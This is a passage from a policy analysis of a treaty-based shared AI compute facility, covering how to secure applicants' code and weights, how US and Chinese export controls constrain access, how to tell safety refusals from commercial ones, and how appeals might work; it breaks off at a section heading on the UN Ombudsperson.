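A contract won't stop a government that badly wants a model. The host state's police can enter the building and take the disks, or its intelligence service can pressure a local administrator to copy files. A treaty could make the site inviolable, as embassies are. A raid would then publicly breach the treaty, but the treaty would do little to prevent the intelligence service from pressuring an administrator.

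The facility can encrypt stored code and weights and split the key among officials from five member states, so that any three together can unlock the data. Police who seized the disks would then be unable to read them. A running job is more exposed, because the machines must hold the key while it runs, and physical attacks could extract it. Staff should therefore be able to cut the power immediately, and two administrators from different states should have to approve any direct access to a user's files.

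A slow outgoing connection is a good defence against theft of model weights. Over a 10 Mbit/s link, copying a model with 70 billion weights takes 31 hours, and copying one with a trillion takes 18 days. The same link could still deliver about 300,000 tokens of model output per second, at about 32 bits per token. Weather maps and other large results would need a separate, monitored exit, and guards would still have to check for hard drives at the door. The slow link would not protect code, because 10 megabytes could be copied in eight seconds.

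Ansari argues that hardware for verifying treaties should be designed to reveal tampering, because nobody can make tampering impossible. The same standard suits a shared building, where other members could put seals on the server racks and watch the cameras from abroad. A host that stole something would then have to expect them to find out. An applicant who can't accept the remaining risk could ask to use a site in another country, if the facility has one.

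### A start-up and its rival's former employee

Suppose a start-up in Nairobi wants to train a translation model with 20 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using training code it has spent two years writing. The run needs

6 × 20 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is well below a ceiling of 10²⁴ but above 10²², so somebody has to read the code. The board's best expert on this kind of training left a competing translation company 14 months ago. He has no current tie to it, so a rule covering only current conflicts of interest would let him review the file.

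The facility should first ask whether the former employee still owns shares in his old company. If he does, he should have no part in the case. If he doesn't, the two-year rule still keeps him away from the code, but his help would be valuable, since he knows better than anyone what to look for. He could read a short version of the signed description and write a list of questions, such as whether the program loads weights that the start-up didn't declare, or whether it needs much less compute than usual to reach the same quality. An engineer on the facility's staff would then read the code on site and give the answers to the rest of the panel. The former employee should not see them, because twenty answers about a new method could amount to a description of it. The facility should also tell the start-up about this arrangement and let it refuse, in which case the facility would have to find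 another expert.

The start-up may ask to hide the part of its program that cleans the training text. Staff can agree, because they can check 500 random records of the cleaned text instead. They can't let the start-up hide the part that updates the weights, since that part would contain any new training method. When the run starts, the scheduling software would compare the program's fingerprint with that of the code the engineer read.

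Suppose the competitor launches a model using a very similar method eight months later. The access log would show that only the engineer opened the code, and the dated fingerprint would prove that the start-up had its version before the review. Neither could show whether the engineer disclosed the method or the competitor developed it independently, which happens often in this field. The facility should investigate and give the start-up an interim report within three months, the deadline the OPCW sets itself. The fund should pay if a leak is more likely than not, because a start-up could almost never prove one beyond doubt.

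## Export controls of host and supplier states

The facility may be legally unable to give a climate scientist access even after vetting her and approving her project. Its machines will almost certainly contain American chips, which remain subject to American law after export. The host state also has its own rules on who may enter the country and whom its residents may serve. A charter that promises equal access to all members' scientists could therefore conflict with the laws of either state.

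### How the law follows a chip

An export licence permits a shipment under conditions that usually still apply after delivery, as they did at KAUST. BIS's *Part 748*, the American rules on licence applications, requires applicants to disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the deal. Omitting such facts voids the licence.

American law can also require permission for later moves, including re-export, which means sending a chip from one foreign country to another, and transfer to a new user in the same country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the foreign direct product rules extend American control to items made abroad with American technology, so the law covers some chips that have never been in the United States. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service a controlled item if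 they know that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with it. Being aware of a "high probability" of a violation counts as knowing, and in July 2025 an exporter paid a $140 million penalty on that basis. A bank that financed a server, or a technician who repaired it, could therefore be liable if they knew that someone else had exported it illegally.

Remote use was long an exception to export controls. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that exception by treating a change in who uses the chips as a transfer, so it can apply even when the machines do not move.

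### The American rules as of December 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and would have rationed chips among them. It also restricted exports of some AI models' weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the withdrawal also removed a special authorisation for approved data centres, which might have suited a pooled facility.

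BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for shipments of Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from the United States to China and Macau. The exporter may ship no more than half as many of these chips to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test them. The buyer must screen its customers so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from eight places, including Iran, Russia and China.

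The presumption of refusal still applies to re-exports and to Chinese-owned firms outside China. A pooled site in Shanghai might therefore get a licence to import H200s directly from the United States, but probably not to buy the same chips from a European distributor.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or owned by a parent there, need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, a question the unenforced Diffusion Rule had left open. For example, a Chinese company's Portuguese subsidiary needs a licence, just as its parent does.

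Under the July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates, advanced chips may enter the country without a licence only if the recipient and all end users are on a named list, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The list includes UAE government agencies, among them the armed forces, and subsidiaries of several large American technology companies. It also includes two Emirati AI firms, G42 and Core42, but *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will be removed if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 2027. The rule doesn't define what counts as becoming a U.S. company.

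Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other partner countries. It would suit a shared facility badly because it puts an allied army on the approved list in advance but makes a university hospital apply, regardless of what either wants to compute.

The November rule on remote access matters most to a pool. Its threshold of about 750 H100s for companies from embargoed countries applies to a single site or to several sites that work as one. Computing power that a customer from elsewhere uses to train or supply models for such a company also counts towards the threshold. Data centres already above it must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The one notable exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online shops, and there is none for science or medicine.

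The rule also makes the choice of host more important. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that chips already needed a licence to enter about 40 countries, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five, but a treaty organisation based in Singapore would not be exempt. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

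Parts of the rule may not last. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access that has not become law. BIS's announcement also stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Anyone negotiating terms for a pool would have to persuade several agencies.

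### What the threshold does to a member's share

Suppose China joins the pool and the charter gives it 5% of a 75,000-chip site, or 3,750 H100s. On BIS's scale, where one H100 scores about 16,000, that share comes to

3,750 × 16,000 = 60 million,

five times the threshold of 12 million. Without a licence, Chinese companies could use no more than 1% of the site between them.

Universities may or may not count towards that 1%. Most law firms describe the rule as covering companies, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads it as covering any entity that people or organisations in the listed countries own or control. On that reading, nearly every Chinese university would count. The facility could ask BIS for an opinion before its members sign the charter, but under BIS's rules, an opinion doesn't commit the agency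 to granting a licence later.

### Europe, China and the host

Even a rich buyer can depend on a foreign government, as Europe's planned gigafactories show. The EU has letters of intent with American chip makers to equip the gigafactories. Such letters normally leave the binding terms for later, and no chip maker can promise an export licence, because only the US government grants them. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said only that it would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. The Nordic and Baltic consortium wants to spread one gigafactory over four countries, and the November threshold would probably apply to all its sites combined.

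China claims similar powers. Its 2020 export control law covers re-exports, and in October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Exports for making advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval. China suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce, but it showed that Beijing could try to control a chip shipment from Taiwan to a European data centre. China's commerce ministry has also warned of countermeasures against the November US rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

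The two systems can place conflicting demands on users. Morgan Lewis notes that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them. A facility whose licence required every user to sign such a clause would exclude these customers, even if it never formally refused them.

The host state controls its border and its banks. Iran belongs to SESAME, a shared research accelerator in Jordan whose members also include Israel, but banking sanctions kept Iran from paying its contributions for years. A host's courts can also restrain its government. In 2008, to carry out UN sanctions, the Netherlands barred Iranians from certain nuclear sites and courses unless they had an exemption. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful discrimination.

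### An Iranian climate scientist

Suppose a climate scientist at a university in Tehran asks to use 100 chips for a month to model rainfall and to spend two weeks on site adapting her program. The board approves both requests. The site is in Thailand, so the chips needed an American export licence, which BIS granted on condition that nobody living in Iran uses them. The Thai government then refuses her a visa.

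She can work around the visa refusal by getting help with her program over a video call, but the licence condition stops the project altogether. Her 100 chips score only 1.6 million, far below the November threshold, so she is barred only because this site needed its own licence. Chips for a site in Norway would not have needed a licence. Even there, American sanctions would bar Americans from providing most services to someone in Iran, so the facility would have to keep its American staff off her project.

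Who prevails in Thailand depends on the facility's legal form:

| Legal arrangement | Licence condition | Visa refusal | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under Thai law | Binds the facility | Stands | Nothing |
| Treaty body, United States not a member | Hard to enforce inside the building, but still binds American suppliers | Stands | Access, until the suppliers stop deliveries |
| Treaty body, United States a member, American law unchanged | Still binds American suppliers | Stands | A strong complaint, but probably no chips |
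| Treaty body with a waiver written into American law | Gives way to the charter | Stands | Remote access |
| The same, with an agreement by the host to admit approved users | Gives way to the charter | Breaches the agreement | Remote access, and the visit if the host complies |

If the United States is not a member of the facility, its officials cannot directly cut off a user they object to. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could put the facility on the Entity List, after which suppliers would need a licence to send it replacement chips, spare parts and software updates. Other users would then lose computing time because the facility had admitted that user, and the members might well ask the user to withdraw.

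US membership in the facility would not by itself protect suppliers who broke American export rules to comply with its charter, because many treaties have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow an International Court of Justice judgment, although the judgment bound the United States internationally. A supplier that violated its export licence to comply with the charter could still be prosecuted in the United States, regardless of US obligations to the other members.

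### Remedies and what they require

A treaty waiver would let the facility's admission decisions replace the conditions in the chips' licences. National Law Review notes that the November rule allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, so BIS could write one for the facility. A later administration could remove it just as easily, and only Congress could protect it more firmly. A 2023 law set a precedent by leading Washington to drop most licences for defence trade with Australia and Britain, but they are two of its closest allies, and the exemption covers only approved users and excludes the most sensitive technology. Congress is unlikely to go further for a pool that includes China, since the House voted overwhelmingly in January 2026 to restrict remote access. Beijing would also have to waive its own controls on parts and materials and allow Chinese users to accept the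 facility's terms.

In a headquarters agreement, the host country grants an international body immunities and promises to admit its visitors. This covers visas but not export controls on chips, and it places no obligation on the United States or China unless one of them is the host. The host may also refuse a visitor despite its promise. The United States agreed in 1947 not to obstruct travel to the UN's headquarters in New York, but in 2014 it refused a visa to Iran's chosen UN ambassador. In 1988 it refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. Similarly, a compute pool with sites in two countries could invite a scientist who was refused entry to one site to work at the other.

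Buying chips from both American and Chinese suppliers would let the facility offer Chinese chips to applicants barred from American ones. China would have to allow the exports without adding its own exclusions, which a Taiwanese applicant might have reason to fear. The United States would also have to agree. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that making certain Chinese chips had probably required an American licence, and that using them without authorisation could bring criminal penalties. The facility would need a written exemption from that guidance, or its American staff and suppliers might refuse to work in the same building as the chips. Buying from both countries is still worthwhile because it prevents one government from cutting off the whole facility.

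A standing general licence would approve a class of users in advance rather than named individuals. It could, for example, let the facility give any civilian researcher it has vetted, from any country, access to up to 100 chips. BIS could grant this without Congress, and its general programme for approved end users survived the November changes. In return, BIS would probably want the names of users from embargoed countries, as it does under the January policy, but China might refuse to let the facility share its scientists' names. As a reasonable compromise, the facility could report yearly totals and give names only when BIS has a specific concern. The licence should also guarantee long notice of withdrawal. In August 2025, BIS gave 120 days' notice when it cancelled the standing approvals that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. AI chips stay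 useful for several years, so the facility should ask for a promise that covers chips already installed.

Giving the scientist access only to outputs would require the least from both governments. The facility's staff would run her rainfall model and publish the results, which she would download like any other reader. American export rules generally don't restrict published information. But a licence that barred use on behalf of people in Iran could still prohibit a job run at her request, so the facility should ask BIS to confirm that openly published work doesn't count as such use. Beijing would have to give the same assurance if the job ran on Chinese chips.

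This is the easiest remedy to obtain, but it would slow her research because she would have to ask someone else to run every change to her program. It also works only for results that can be public. A hospital in Tehran, for example, could not use it to adapt a model to its own patients' records.

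## Telling a safety refusal from a commercial one

A government can cite security when it blocks a foreign project under its export controls, and the facility's board could refuse one on safety grounds. In either case, the applicant may suspect that the decision was really meant to protect another company's sales. An incumbent company would gain from such a refusal, but reviewers will want its advice because it knows more than almost anyone about what can go wrong.

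The compute ceiling can also be suspected of serving commercial interests. Companies that trained larger models before the treaty could keep selling access to them, while nobody else could train a model as large. This protects those companies whether or not anyone intended it to. Defenders of the ceiling reply that a project can be both dangerous and competitive. A newcomer's model good enough to win customers from a leading company probably has much the same dangerous abilities as that company's models. If benefiting existing companies were enough to disprove a safety claim, nobody could ever refuse a capable newcomer on safety grounds.

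### The promise of peaceful nuclear technology

Countries have had this argument under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* stresses that the article also obliges members to help each other through the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* argues that the right is not an entitlement and that suppliers keep broad discretion over whom they help.

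The treaty supports both readings. Article III forbids members to supply certain nuclear items to states without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can check how those states use the material. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, fifteen supplier states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971 to discuss such exports. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed and wrote stricter guidelines. Many developing states say these guidelines infringe their right to nuclear technology, and a working paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties demands full respect for that right.

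The suppliers weakened their own case in 2008, when they exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India had never joined the NPT, yet the rule still applied to states that had. A 2016 Carnegie Endowment study reports the charge that some governments supported the exemption for strategic reasons that had little to do with preventing the spread of weapons. American, French and Russian companies also hoped to sell reactors to India.

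The dispute continues. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists peaceful uses among the issues dividing members after this year's review conference. A compute charter could avoid part of the dispute by specifying who decides when a state has met the conditions for access, and by barring suppliers from refusing a state once it has qualified.

### India's rocket engines

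In January 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquefied gases, and the technology to build more. India said it wanted to launch satellites. The United States said the deal broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that restrict missile exports. In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the sanctions banned licensed American exports to the agencies, imports from them and government contracts with them for two years.

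Indians suspected a commercial motive, and there is some evidence for it. In a 1992 press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, a State Department spokeswoman admitted that an American company had discussed selling India an engine, though she said it had dropped the idea on its own. Sanskriti Magazine, quoting a book by the space writer Brian Harvey, names General Dynamics as an American bidder and says its price was prohibitive. According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, France was another possible seller, but it asked a high price and apparently restricted ISRO's use of the engine for commercial launches. A limit on commercial launches does nothing to prevent missiles, so if the report is right, it is the clearest sign of a commercial motive. But a manager at the French engine's maker said that his government had refused clearance and that no offer was made, according to another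 1992 report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education.

The safety claim had some basis too. India tested a ballistic missile, Agni, in 1989. Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan* reports that the United States banned sales of missile-testing devices to India's space programme that year, before the contract existed. The Wire Science argues that cryogenic engines make poor weapons because fuelling one and loading it onto a rocket takes days. That is a good answer to safety concerns about the engines, but a weaker one to concerns about the technology and training in the contract, which might have helped with other rockets.

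The settlement of July 1993 fits both the safety and the commercial explanation. India received finished engines but not the technology to make them, which limited what missile engineers could learn and kept India dependent on a supplier. But the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Washington had offered Russia "billions" in possible contracts, including a chance to launch American commercial satellites. A government that mainly wanted to protect its launch companies would hardly have invited a cheap competitor into their market.

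Anyone who judged the refusal only by which American companies profited would have had to ignore either the lost engine sale or the new Russian competition. The refusal delayed India without stopping it, much as the dispute over a Cray supercomputer did. An Indian cryogenic engine finally carried a satellite to orbit in 2014.

### How trade law handles the charge

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules address the suspicion that a safety restriction is really commercial. Article XX of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, lets states restrict trade to protect health and for several other purposes. The restrictions must not involve "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions, or be a "disguised restriction" on trade, according to the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*.

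A companion agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health is more specific. Victor, of the Council on Foreign Relations, summarises its three conditions for a state that departs from international standards. The state must base the measure on a scientific risk assessment, treat comparable situations alike and restrict trade no more than necessary. According to teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), governments wanted these conditions because the technical complexity of a health rule makes it a "particularly deceptive" trade barrier. AI safety tests are at least as hard for an outsider to check as health rules.

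Trade judges decide whether a measure is necessary by asking how much it contributes to its goal and whether the state had a reasonable alternative (Dawar and Ronen, 2016, *How 'Necessary'?*). Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, counts 17 defences that failed because the measure was not necessary or not closely enough related to its goal, and 12 that failed because the state applied the measure unfairly. Judges can reach either conclusion without proving what officials secretly wanted.

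Security has its own exception, Article XXI. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades states disagreed about whether anybody could review such a claim. A WTO panel first ruled on it in 2019, after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. According to extracts on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog (2019), the panel reasoned in four steps:

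1. Judges decide for themselves whether an emergency exists, and the state's own opinion does not settle it.
2. The state chooses its security interests but must act in good faith, so it cannot simply relabel trade interests as security.
3. It must explain those interests, in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict.
4. The measure must be at least plausible as a way of protecting them.

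Russia passed the panel's test because it was in conflict with Ukraine. The last step was easy to meet, and the panel did not have to decide whether Russia also gained economically. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, later tried to distinguish political motives from economic ones.

In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled against the United States over its duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which exempted several countries. The panel did not find that the United States had acted during an emergency (WTO, 2022). A second panel rejected the US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) describes the high threshold this panel applied. The panel accepted that people had concerns about human rights in Hong Kong but noted that relations had not broken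 down.

Neither ruling changed American policy. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because Washington has blocked the appointment of its judges. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) went further, proposing that a panel should only note a security claim and never review it.

A compute charter can borrow the first three steps, but the last is too lenient for a facility that promises access. Almost any refusal of a capable AI model would pass as a "plausible" safety measure. The emergency test would also miss most real dangers, since someone could misuse a biological model in peacetime.

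A shared facility might face the same charge if it subsidised its members' companies. Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2026) classes the EU's new funding for AI gigafactories as "certainly harmful" to foreign commercial interests.

### The same charge against AI developers

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was stoking fear to bend rules to its own advantage (Pietsch 2025, Bloomberg). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

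Clark's reply does not answer the charge, but the text of the laws helps to. The California law that Anthropic endorsed that year places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A rule that costs an incumbent more than its small rivals is a poor way to keep those rivals out, though it might discourage a start-up from growing past the threshold, and an incumbent can usually afford more lawyers. A global ceiling deserves more suspicion on this count because it takes away newcomers' chance to catch up.

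Some restrictions are not presented as safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. Their reason is an ordinary commercial one, since distillation lets a rival copy expensive work cheaply. Distillation can also produce a model without the original's safeguards, so the clause may sometimes prevent harm. But it bars harmless projects that compete with the companies and does not cover dangerous ones that don't.

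If the facility hosted a model on such terms, its staff would be enforcing one company's commercial interest against the members. The facility should ask for a waiver or prefer models whose licences allow distillation, as DeepSeek's does for R1. If it has to accept the clause, it should record any resulting refusals as licence matters and keep them out of the safety statistics.

A dispute from August 2026 shows how motives can mix. SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI, bought the maker of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. SpaceX was already training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

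OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. It also said it had to make sure customers used its upcoming model, Astra, properly. It did not give competition as a reason. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, concludes that the decision makes access to models a competitive tool and strengthens Codex.

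Distrust, safety concerns and competition would all have led OpenAI to the same decision, and an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. A private company doesn't have to explain how it weighed its reasons, but the facility would have to, because its members would have given up their own clusters in return for access.

### Four tests for a board

The board can check whether a refusal would make sense without a commercial motive, even though it cannot observe motives directly. Trade law and the cases above suggest four tests.

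To check whether the same project from an incumbent would be refused, staff can remove the names from the file and give it to a second group of reviewers, or compare it with past decisions. Incumbents with their own machines may never apply, so the board should also look at what treaty inspectors let them run in their own data centres. A refusal is suspect if the treaty allows an incumbent to use the same data, method and amount of compute there.

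When the board refuses a workload on safety grounds, it should list the narrower conditions it considered and say why each would leave too much risk. It also has to check that none of these conditions serves a commercial purpose. Keeping model weights on site, for example, reduces the risk of theft but also keeps the applicant a customer. The board should therefore state which danger each condition reduces. Nobody could have done this for the reported French limit on commercial launches.

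**Who gave the risk evidence?** An interested party can be right, but its objection carries less information. Suppose 1% of large language-model projects are dangerous, and an incumbent objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. After its objection, the chance that a project is dangerous is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%.

If a laboratory with nothing to gain objects to 90% of the dangerous projects but only 5% of the harmless ones, its objection raises the chance that a project is dangerous from about 1% to about 15%. These percentages are invented, but an objection from anyone who objects to nearly everything is weak evidence of danger. The board should treat a competitor's warning as a tip and have its own staff repeat the test behind it. If the competitor will not share enough for staff to repeat the test, the board should not count the warning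 as a ground for refusal.

**Who gains from a refusal?** The board should record which companies and states would lose customers or influence if the project succeeded, and apply its conflict-of-interest rules to them. This test comes last because it is the weakest. Nearly every useful project threatens someone's business, so the board should demand better evidence for a refusal when someone gains from it, but should not dismiss good evidence for that reason.

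If a refusal fails these tests, the file should go to new reviewers rather than be approved automatically, because a biased accuser may have found a real danger.

### A national language model just under the ceiling

Suppose Indonesia asks to train a language model for its schools, courts and ministries, covering Javanese and other languages that foreign models handle badly. It would have 30 billion weights and train on 5 trillion tokens:

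6 × 30 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is just under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could finish it in a little over five days. An American company that sells AI services to Indonesian ministries warns the board, through the US government, that the model would help hackers.

The board has approved two earlier general-purpose runs of more than 8 × 10²³ FLOP, both from universities in countries with leading AI companies, so it needs a relevant difference to refuse Indonesia's. There might be one in the training text. If a third of that text came from a much larger model, the finished model could be more capable than is usual for its compute, and the board should examine that third before deciding.

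Being close to the ceiling is not a reason to refuse. Staff can set the scheduling software to stop the run at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would leave Indonesia at most 10²³ FLOP for later training of the same model. They can also remove text on hacking tools from the data and test the model before its weights leave. The company suggests that Indonesia fine-tune the company's own model instead. This might well be safer, but Indonesia wants a model that no foreign company can withdraw. The board shouldn't treat an offer that defeats the applicant's lawful purpose as a narrower condition.

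The company's evidence is a test of its own model, which took several hundred times as much compute to train. Staff would learn more from public models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. If those models give hackers no serious help, the objection is weak. If they do, the compute ceiling is too high, and the facility should use its emergency power to lower it for everyone, including the universities whose runs it approved.

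The company would lose customers if Indonesia succeeded, which is a reason to keep its staff from working on the case. Indonesia has an interest too, since it can call any refusal protectionism. A model for courts and ministries could also help Indonesian police monitor critics. None of these tests address that concern, and the project review would have to consider it. Unless the synthetic text or the test results reveal something new, the board should approve the run with the hard stop and the tests.

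### Who should judge

| Judge | Strength | How somebody could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Know the machines and can decide within days | Incumbents trained many of them and may be their next employers |
| Expert board | Can weigh evidence and give reasons | Grants, consulting work, pressure from home governments, reliance on incumbents' data |
| Member states | Can make a decision stick | Trading votes, favours to allies, one state's veto |
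| Outside court | Has no stake in the facility's business | States can block judges' appointments, withhold evidence or ignore rulings |

Technical staff are well placed to judge whether a run matches its declaration, but poorly placed to judge whether a refusal is for safety or commercial reasons. Few people can assess a frontier training method, and most of those who can have worked for the companies that would gain from a refusal. A cooling-off period makes staff less likely to favor a future employer, but it does less about friendships or an honest engineer's tendency to see a former employer's practices as the only safe ones.

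Member states have the worst record at deciding individual cases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India shows that a group can relax its rules for a large partner. When a group needs consensus, one dispute can block every decision. The 2015, 2022 and 2026 NPT review conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). States should vote on general rules, such as the ceiling, instead of individual cases, because a state that votes for a rule to hurt a rival is also bound by it.

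A court is the hardest body to lobby, but it depends most on states' consent, as the stalled steel ruling shows. A powerful member would probably insist on a clause that lets it decide for itself what its security requires. The charter could allow that member to withhold its own chips or staff on security grounds, but not to order the facility to refuse the project.

In December 2024, the United States proposed a way to avoid judging a state's motive. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) describes the proposal, under which a state hurt by a security measure could claim compensation and nobody would review the security claim. For a compute pool, the difficulty is setting the amount. Indonesia's run needs about 625,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $1.6 million at $2.50 an hour, and a government protecting a company with billions in sales would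 readily pay that. Compensation would have to reflect what the finished model was worth to Indonesia, or give the country a larger share of the machines for several years.

An expert board is therefore the least bad judge of individual refusals. The mixed membership and disclosure rules it needs for weapons review would also make it harder to capture. A court would do better to review only whether the board applied its published tests, because judges could decide that from the case file without assessing how dangerous a language model is.

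## Appeals against refusal

A careful expert board will refuse many harmless projects, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify refusal. An appeal can't change that, but it can establish whether the board had its facts right and whether some condition would have made the project safe enough.

An applicant needs to know that the facility has refused her and why, so that she can correct any mistake. The facility should show her as much of the evidence as it safely can. Someone who took no part in the refusal should decide the appeal by a fixed date. If she wins, she should get a useful remedy even if her grant or the growing season has ended in the meantime.

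### Appeals that already exist

BIS's *Part 756* sets out how to challenge an American export decision, such as the denial of a licence. Anyone directly and adversely affected has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the agency. The Under Secretary can pass the case to another BIS official and turn down a request for a hearing. The appeal decision must come with written reasons "within a reasonable time", and it is final. The original decision usually stays in force during the appeal. The rules do not require BIS to publish how many appeals succeed.

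An exporter gets reasons for a refusal, but the head of the agency that refused decides the appeal, with no real deadline. Organisations on the Entity List can't use this procedure to be removed from it. They have to ask a committee of government departments, which can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

When supplier law forces a shared facility to refuse a scientist, the 45-day limit for challenging the licence condition that excludes her will probably have passed by the time she finds out. The limit runs from the date on BIS's notice, so the facility would have to contest bad conditions when it receives the licence.

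The Commerce Department has better rules for private satellites that photograph the Earth. Officials must presume that an applicant will comply unless they have "specific, credible evidence to the contrary", and they must decide within 60 days, according to CustomsMobile's *License grant or denial*, an unofficial copy of the rules. Companies can appeal against a denial, a missed deadline, a licence condition or the tier that officials assign to their system (Syfert's *Grounds for adjudication by the Secretary*). A compute facility should allow all of these appeals, because a condition can make an approved project as useless as a refused one.

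EU research funding offers narrower redress. A rejected applicant to Horizon Europe has 30 days to request a review, which can examine whether the evaluators followed the procedure but not whether they judged the science correctly. Redress in EuroHPC JU's access calls appears to be similarly limited. A procedural review is tolerable in a competition with regular cut-off dates, because rejected applicants can improve their proposals and try again. It would do little for someone the facility had refused as dangerous, since any mistake would probably be in the facts or the judgement.

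### The Kadi case

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets within days. He denied the connection, but nobody showed him the evidence or asked for his response.

Kadi challenged the freezing of his assets in the EU's courts and lost in 2005, when judges held that they had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a UN decision. In September 2008 the Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had given him no reasons and no chance to answer them, which also prevented the courts from reviewing the freeze. The Court accepted that the authorities didn't have to warn him before the first freeze, since he could have moved his money. That reasoning doesn't apply when a compute facility refuses an applicant, because advance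 notice wouldn't let the applicant move the facility's chips.

Kadi's assets stayed frozen after he won, because the Court gave the EU three months to correct its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, read his comments and listed him again. He won again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in July 2013, holding that at least one of the stated reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis. The UN had already taken him off its own list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

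The 2013 standard would suit a facility well. It lets a refusal stand on one good reason even if the others fail, but reasons that cannot be supported do not count. The three-month repair period is a warning, because an appeal is not much of a remedy if the appeals body can only order the facility to reissue its refusal in a better form.

### The UN's Ombudsperson

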